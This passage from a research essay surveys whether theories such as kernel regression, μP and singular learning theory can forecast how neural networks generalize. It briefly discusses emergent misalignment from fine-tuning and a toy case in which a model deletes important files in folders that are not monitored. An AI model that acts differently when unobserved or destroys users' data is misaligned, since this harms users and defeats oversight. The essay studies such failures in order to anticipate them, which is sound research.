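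Such mistakes are much easier to make with language models. People labelled a feature "toxic persona" after reading examples, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that persona explanations may be more correlational than mechanistic. The label can also mislead people about interventions. If a persona causes the misalignment, pushing the model away from it during fine-tuning should help. But Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while pushing in a random direction lowered it. They suggested afterwards that training had compensated for the push, which may be correct but is accommodation. The experiment also used only one random seed per condition.

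A proposed mechanism that has never predicted anything correctly, including the effects of interventions, is hard to distinguish from a persuasive story. The explanation of modular addition passed that test, and the persona account has passed parts of it. Neither had to forecast training outcomes to do so, which is a reason not to make such forecasts the only measure of understanding. But anyone who claims that a mechanism explains how training generalizes should be able to use it to forecast the results of some new training runs.

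Researchers could test how much examining a model's activations helps people predict its generalization. They could give two groups of forecasters the same datasets and past results, let only one group examine the activations, and ask both to predict the results of fine-tuning runs that nobody has tried. Some of these runs should use data whose content and effects seem unrelated, like the invalid mathematics solutions. If the group with access forecast no better, knowing the mechanism might still help researchers repair models, but it wouldn't yet have improved predictions of how they generalize.

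## Formal theory as the target

A formal theory would let theorists derive the result of training from assumptions about the data, the architecture and the learning rule, whereas mechanistic work starts from a network that has already been trained. The derivation would both predict the result and explain it. But theorists can only do this for networks much simpler than the ones people use.

Simon and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of realistic networks is beginning to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. They chose the name because mechanics is the study of how forces move objects, and training moves a network's parameters in directions that depend on the data and the learning rule.

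### What the theory would have to do

They set seven requirements. The theory should be fundamental, meaning that it follows from a basic description of training, and it should be mathematical. It should be predictive, so that simple, repeatable experiments can check its claims. It should be comprehensive enough to cover the training process, the finished weights and what happens inside the network, but intuitive enough to make deep learning less mysterious. It should also be useful to engineers and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

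A forecasting benchmark would directly test only one of these requirements, that a theory be predictive. A program that forecasts from an archive of past runs could be predictive and useful without being fundamental or intuitive.

Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees such as generalization bounds. But an average-case theory, however accurate, can't provide the worst-case guarantees Hubinger wanted from a test of understanding.

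They cite five lines of evidence that the theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has many layers but can compute only linear functions. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first.
2. Networks often become easier to analyse in a limit, such as infinitely wide layers.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, including scaling laws.
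4. Theorists can work out the effects of some training settings separately from everything else.
5. Different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One of the simple laws concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the parameters change. When researchers compute each training step from the whole dataset, the largest curvature usually rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising. In a direction with curvature s, a step with learning rate r multiplies the distance from the minimum by roughly 1 − rs. If r = 0.1, the factor is −0.5 at s = 15, so each step halves the distance, but it is −1.5 at s = 25, so the parameters overshoot further each time. When s rises above 20, which is 2/r, the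 growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, and the curvature falls again. Theorists understand less well why the curvature rises in the first place, and they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

### A solvable case: kernel regression

Kernel regression is a learning method that theorists understand much better than neural networks. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. To predict the output for a new input, the method takes a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen to fit the training outputs. Some versions include a ridge, a penalty that keeps the weights small but loosens the fit. Without one, the method fits the training data exactly.

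*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a kernel describes how a neural network changes during training. The kernel depends on the network's architecture.

Just as a sound is a sum of pure tones, the function that the method has to learn is a sum of patterns called modes. Each mode i has an eigenvalue λ_i, which measures how strongly the kernel favours that mode on the data in question. The number v_i is how much of the mode the target function contains. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived a formula for the average error on new inputs. For n random training examples with no ridge and no noise in the outputs, the calculation has three steps:

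1. Find the number κ that solves n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ).
2. Calculate the learnability of each mode, L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the expected squared error, [n/(n − Σ L_i²)] × Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i².

Suppose a kernel has 10 favoured modes with an eigenvalue of 1 and 1,000 others with an eigenvalue of 0.001. With 19 training examples, κ is about 0.1, the learnability is about 0.91 for each favoured mode and 0.0099 for each of the others, and the factor in front of the sum is about 1.79. The expected error is 1.79 × 0.09² ≈ 0.015 if the target is a single favoured mode of size 1, and 1.79 × 0.99² ≈ 1.75 if it is one of the other modes, also of size 1.

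The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data. With no examples, the method predicts zero everywhere, so the error is 1 for either target.

| Training examples | Error if the target is a favoured mode | Error if it is one of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| 19 | 0.015 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | Below 0.00001 | 0.52 |

For the second target, the method does worse with a few examples than with none, and it needs just over 100 to do better than predicting zero. Someone who had seen only the errors for 0 and 11 examples would probably conclude that more data increases the error.

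### Why this forecast is also an explanation

The first step of the calculation shows that, without a ridge, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to exactly n, the number of training examples. For a fixed n, one mode can therefore become more learnable only if others become less so. In the example, the ten favoured modes account for about 9.1 of the total of 19, and the other 1,000 account for the remaining 9.9.

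This also explains how the error can exceed 1. With only 19 examples, a mixture of favoured modes can closely match the true target at the training points. The kernel is biased towards that mixture, so its predictions have large errors everywhere else. The error peaks at about 11 examples, roughly enough to learn the ten favoured modes and little else.

We can also use the theory to answer Woodward's what-if questions. Suppose we change the kernel so that the eigenvalue of one of the 1,000 modes rises from 0.001 to 1. With 19 examples, the error on that mode falls from 1.75 to 0.018. The error on each of the original ten rises from 0.015 to 0.018, because they now compete with another strong mode. A curve fitted to past errors couldn't predict either change. The theory is also intelligible in de Regt's sense, since we can tell which way both errors will move before calculating anything.

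*The Eigenlearning Framework* also uses the budget to predict, without training a network, a failure on the task of deciding whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones. For a large class of kernels, including those of ordinary fully connected networks, reducing the expected squared error to e takes at least 2^(d−1) × (1 − √e) examples when d is odd. With 21 bits and a target error of 0.25, this minimum is about 524,000 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

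The three-step formula assumes that new inputs are of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution generalization. But the kernel itself determines a prediction for every input. *The Eigenlearning Framework* suggests using this to study whether a learner picks up the function its developers want or an undesirable but simpler one. The file-deletion example is such a case, with x₁ = 1 for an important file and x₂ = 1 for a monitored folder. Suppose the network behaves like kernel regression with the kernel

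K(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + 4x₂x₂′

After training, its output is (x₁ + 4x₂)/5. For an important file in an unmonitored folder, the output is 0.2, much closer to "delete" than to "ask". A theorist could therefore forecast the dangerous behaviour without testing that case. Success on tested cases couldn't justify such a forecast, but the forecast depends on the assumption that the network behaves like kernel regression with this kernel.

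### Why it covers few real networks

The budget is a theorem, but the error formula depends on an approximation that researchers have tested experimentally but not proved. It worked well in *The Eigenlearning Framework*'s experiments, which included fully connected networks with 500 units per layer and simple image tasks. In one experiment, it still worked with only 20 units per layer.

The formula also requires the eigenvalues and the composition of the target, which nobody knows exactly for real data. The researchers estimated them from a large sample of images. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler way to get the eigenvalues, which is to multiply together the variances of the data in each direction. Suppose the variance is 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another. For one common type of kernel,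 the eigenvalue is 0.5 for a straight-line pattern in the first direction, 0.5² = 0.25 for a quadratic pattern and 0.5³ = 0.125 for a cubic one. All three are higher than the 0.1 for a straight line in the second direction, so the kernel would learn even the cubic pattern in the first direction before the straight line in the second.

They proved versions of this rule for data with a bell-shaped distribution and found that real images are close enough to that distribution for the rule to work. Using labelled images to estimate the target, they predicted how the error of kernel regression falls with more data on three image collections, including ImageNet. They also found that some neural networks outside the kernel limit learned patterns in the predicted order, which is encouraging, although the order is easier to predict than the error.

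The biggest obstacle is that most useful networks don't behave like their kernels. In the infinite-width limit of *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the network's internal representations hardly change during training, which theorists call "lazy" training. Real networks learn new features, such as detectors for eyes or wheels, which a fixed kernel can't do.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with the corresponding infinite-width kernel. They trained both to tell dogs from horses, using increasing amounts of data. The network's error scaled as the number of examples to the power −0.307, and the kernel's as the power −0.213. With 100 times as much data, the network's error would fall to about 24% of its starting value and the kernel's to about 37%. The relative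 gap keeps growing with more data, so a forecaster couldn't remove it with a fixed correction. In another test, making the network much wider eventually made it worse, as its error approached the kernel's.

The kernel theory may still be useful for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning. If so, a kernel might approximately describe how training on one subject affects answers on another. But a theorist would need that particular model's kernel, which comes from its pretraining, and would have to explain pretraining separately.

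Simon himself writes in the blog post *lets solve learning rules* that neural networks are still too poorly understood for a theory of generalization, and that researchers need to understand their training dynamics first.

### Choosing a learning rate for a larger model

In the lazy limit, theorists divide the last layer's weights by the square root of the width. If they divide by the width itself, the earlier layers have to change more to compensate, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. Working out how the other layers must scale led to the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, which has produced the most useful predictions of any formal theory of deep learning so far.

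The forecasts concern the learning rate. Developers would like to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but the best value normally falls as the network gets wider. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer. In a training step, the changes to its weights tend to push this sum in the same direction, so doubling the width roughly doubles the effect of the step. With the usual optimizers for language models, μP therefore halves the learning rate of the hidden layers when the width doubles. If 0.008 worked best for these layers at a width of 256, a developer would use 0.0005 at a width of 4,096.

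In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his work, Simon compared this to testing a small model of a bridge. Strength doesn't grow in proportion to size, which is why ants can support many times their own weight and people can't. Engineers can learn from the small bridge only if they know which quantities to keep the same. He said developers used μP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it has since become part of how they think about scaling up models.

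The forecast came well before a full explanation of why it works. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) presents what its authors call the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a fixed value as width grows, and it covers only linear networks. The forecast also covers only changes in width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer training runs still needed lower learning rates, so it combined μP with a separate rule based on the cube root of the run's length. If the learning rate is inversely proportional to that cube root, a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

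The explanation for μP's success may also be partly wrong. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the explanation's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in realistic settings. After that, weight decay, the penalty on large weights, keeps networks of different widths changing at similar rates. The paper concluded that μP mostly acts like a learning-rate warm-up, and that developers could largely replace it with a different warm-up schedule.

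The amount of weight decay matters too. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters. If developers increase the training data in proportion, as Hoffmann's rule recommends, training takes about four times as many steps. Weight decay usually shrinks the weights by the same amount at each step, so its total effect also quadruples. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the best learning rate then drifts as networks get wider. Reducing the shrinkage per step to keep the total constant largely stopped the drift, but the researchers point out that no basic principle requires the total to be constant.

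Hoffmann's team gave good advice about model size but was largely wrong about why earlier advice had differed, and μP may be a similar case. Accurate forecasts made developers confident in the theory behind them, but only experiments on the theory's assumptions showed why the forecasts were accurate. A benchmark that scored only the recommended learning rates would not have revealed this.

### Singular learning theory

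Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are among the theorists who hope to build a theory of training on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the parameters and gives more weight to settings that fit the data better. With n training examples, the learner prefers the kind of solution for which this sum is lowest:

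n × (average loss) + c × ln n

The learning coefficient, c, measures complexity. It is low when many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well, so the solution takes up a large share of all possible settings.

Suppose a simple solution has c = 10 and a complicated one has c = 50, but the complicated one's loss is lower by 0.001. With 10,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 10 points from its lower loss and loses about 368 for its complexity, so the learner selects the simple one. With a million examples, it gains 1,000 and loses about 553, so the learner selects the complicated one. The switch comes at about 530,000 examples. The two solutions could behave very differently out of distribution, yet the loss would change by only 0.001 at the switch, which someone watching the loss curve could easily miss.

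If theorists could calculate such switches for a language model, they could warn developers about a change that ordinary forecasts of loss would not reveal. One supporter argued on a forum that few other approaches could lead to strong claims about a model before it finishes training, which matters if the model might be dangerous to test. But real training follows a single path from a random start, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs every setting of the parameters, so training may never reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer.

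A sceptic in the same discussion doubted the value of basic science that has no clear route to making AI safer. A mathematician who works on the theory asked whether he would change his mind if the theory led to nontrivial claims about fine-tuning that experiments then confirmed. The sceptic said he would change his view a lot if the theory yielded interesting predictions or notably better predictions of how models behave, even in a limited set of cases. The mathematician accepted that the theory had not yet produced such results. They disagreed about how promising the theory is, but both treated successful predictions as the evidence that mattered.

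### Is the theory useful, and is it about the right thing?

A reviewer on another forum thought Simon and colleagues' paper made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, theorists have mainly used learning mechanics to produce more learning mechanics, which explains results that people already knew. The reviewer accepted μP as an exception, but argued that people could have found similar rules through experiments or toy models. Engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind hadn't helped them with language models. The reviewer also objected that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model.

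The complaint that formal theory explains results already known is a worry about accommodation, and it applies to any account of generalization. It is weaker against the kernel theory, which gives numerical predictions for new datasets, and against μP, which developers have used to choose settings for models they hadn't yet trained. Even if μP could have been found by experiment, the theory still has some value, because someone who finds a rule by experiment has to guess how far it extends. However, Kosson's results show that the theorists had partly guessed too.

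Because the theory's sophisticated mathematics explains so little about the best language models, one commenter suggested that perhaps researchers should study the data instead. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this in a principled way from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Without a theory of what tasks have in common, it is hard to predict how training on one will affect another.

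The reviewer replied that the learner also matters, since a rock won't generalize however much data it gets. The kernel example supports both views. With the same kernel, changing the target from a favoured mode to one of the others raised the error from 0.015 to 1.75. Changing the kernel nearly eliminated the error on the second target. Because every kernel has the same budget, no kernel is good at learning everything. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs theories of both data and how networks learn from it, and they list a theory of data among their open problems.

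Simon and colleagues answer the charge of uselessness by arguing that partial theories already help. They cite scaling laws, μP, new optimizers partly motivated by theory, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. Scaling laws are weak support, because researchers fitted them to data and still can't derive the exponents from theory. The other examples are better evidence that theory can help engineers, but none of them is a theory of how a language model generalizes. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to take considerable time. They point out that major sciences have usually needed decades, but also that researchers can measure every weight in a network and run experiments easily, which few other sciences allow.

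They also accept that their theory may never cover everything people want to predict. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They describe this last group as the farthest from learning mechanics, and they include in it Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. Just as a physicist can't predict what someone will say by studying atoms, a theorist who could derive every loss curve might still be unable to predict that training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis.
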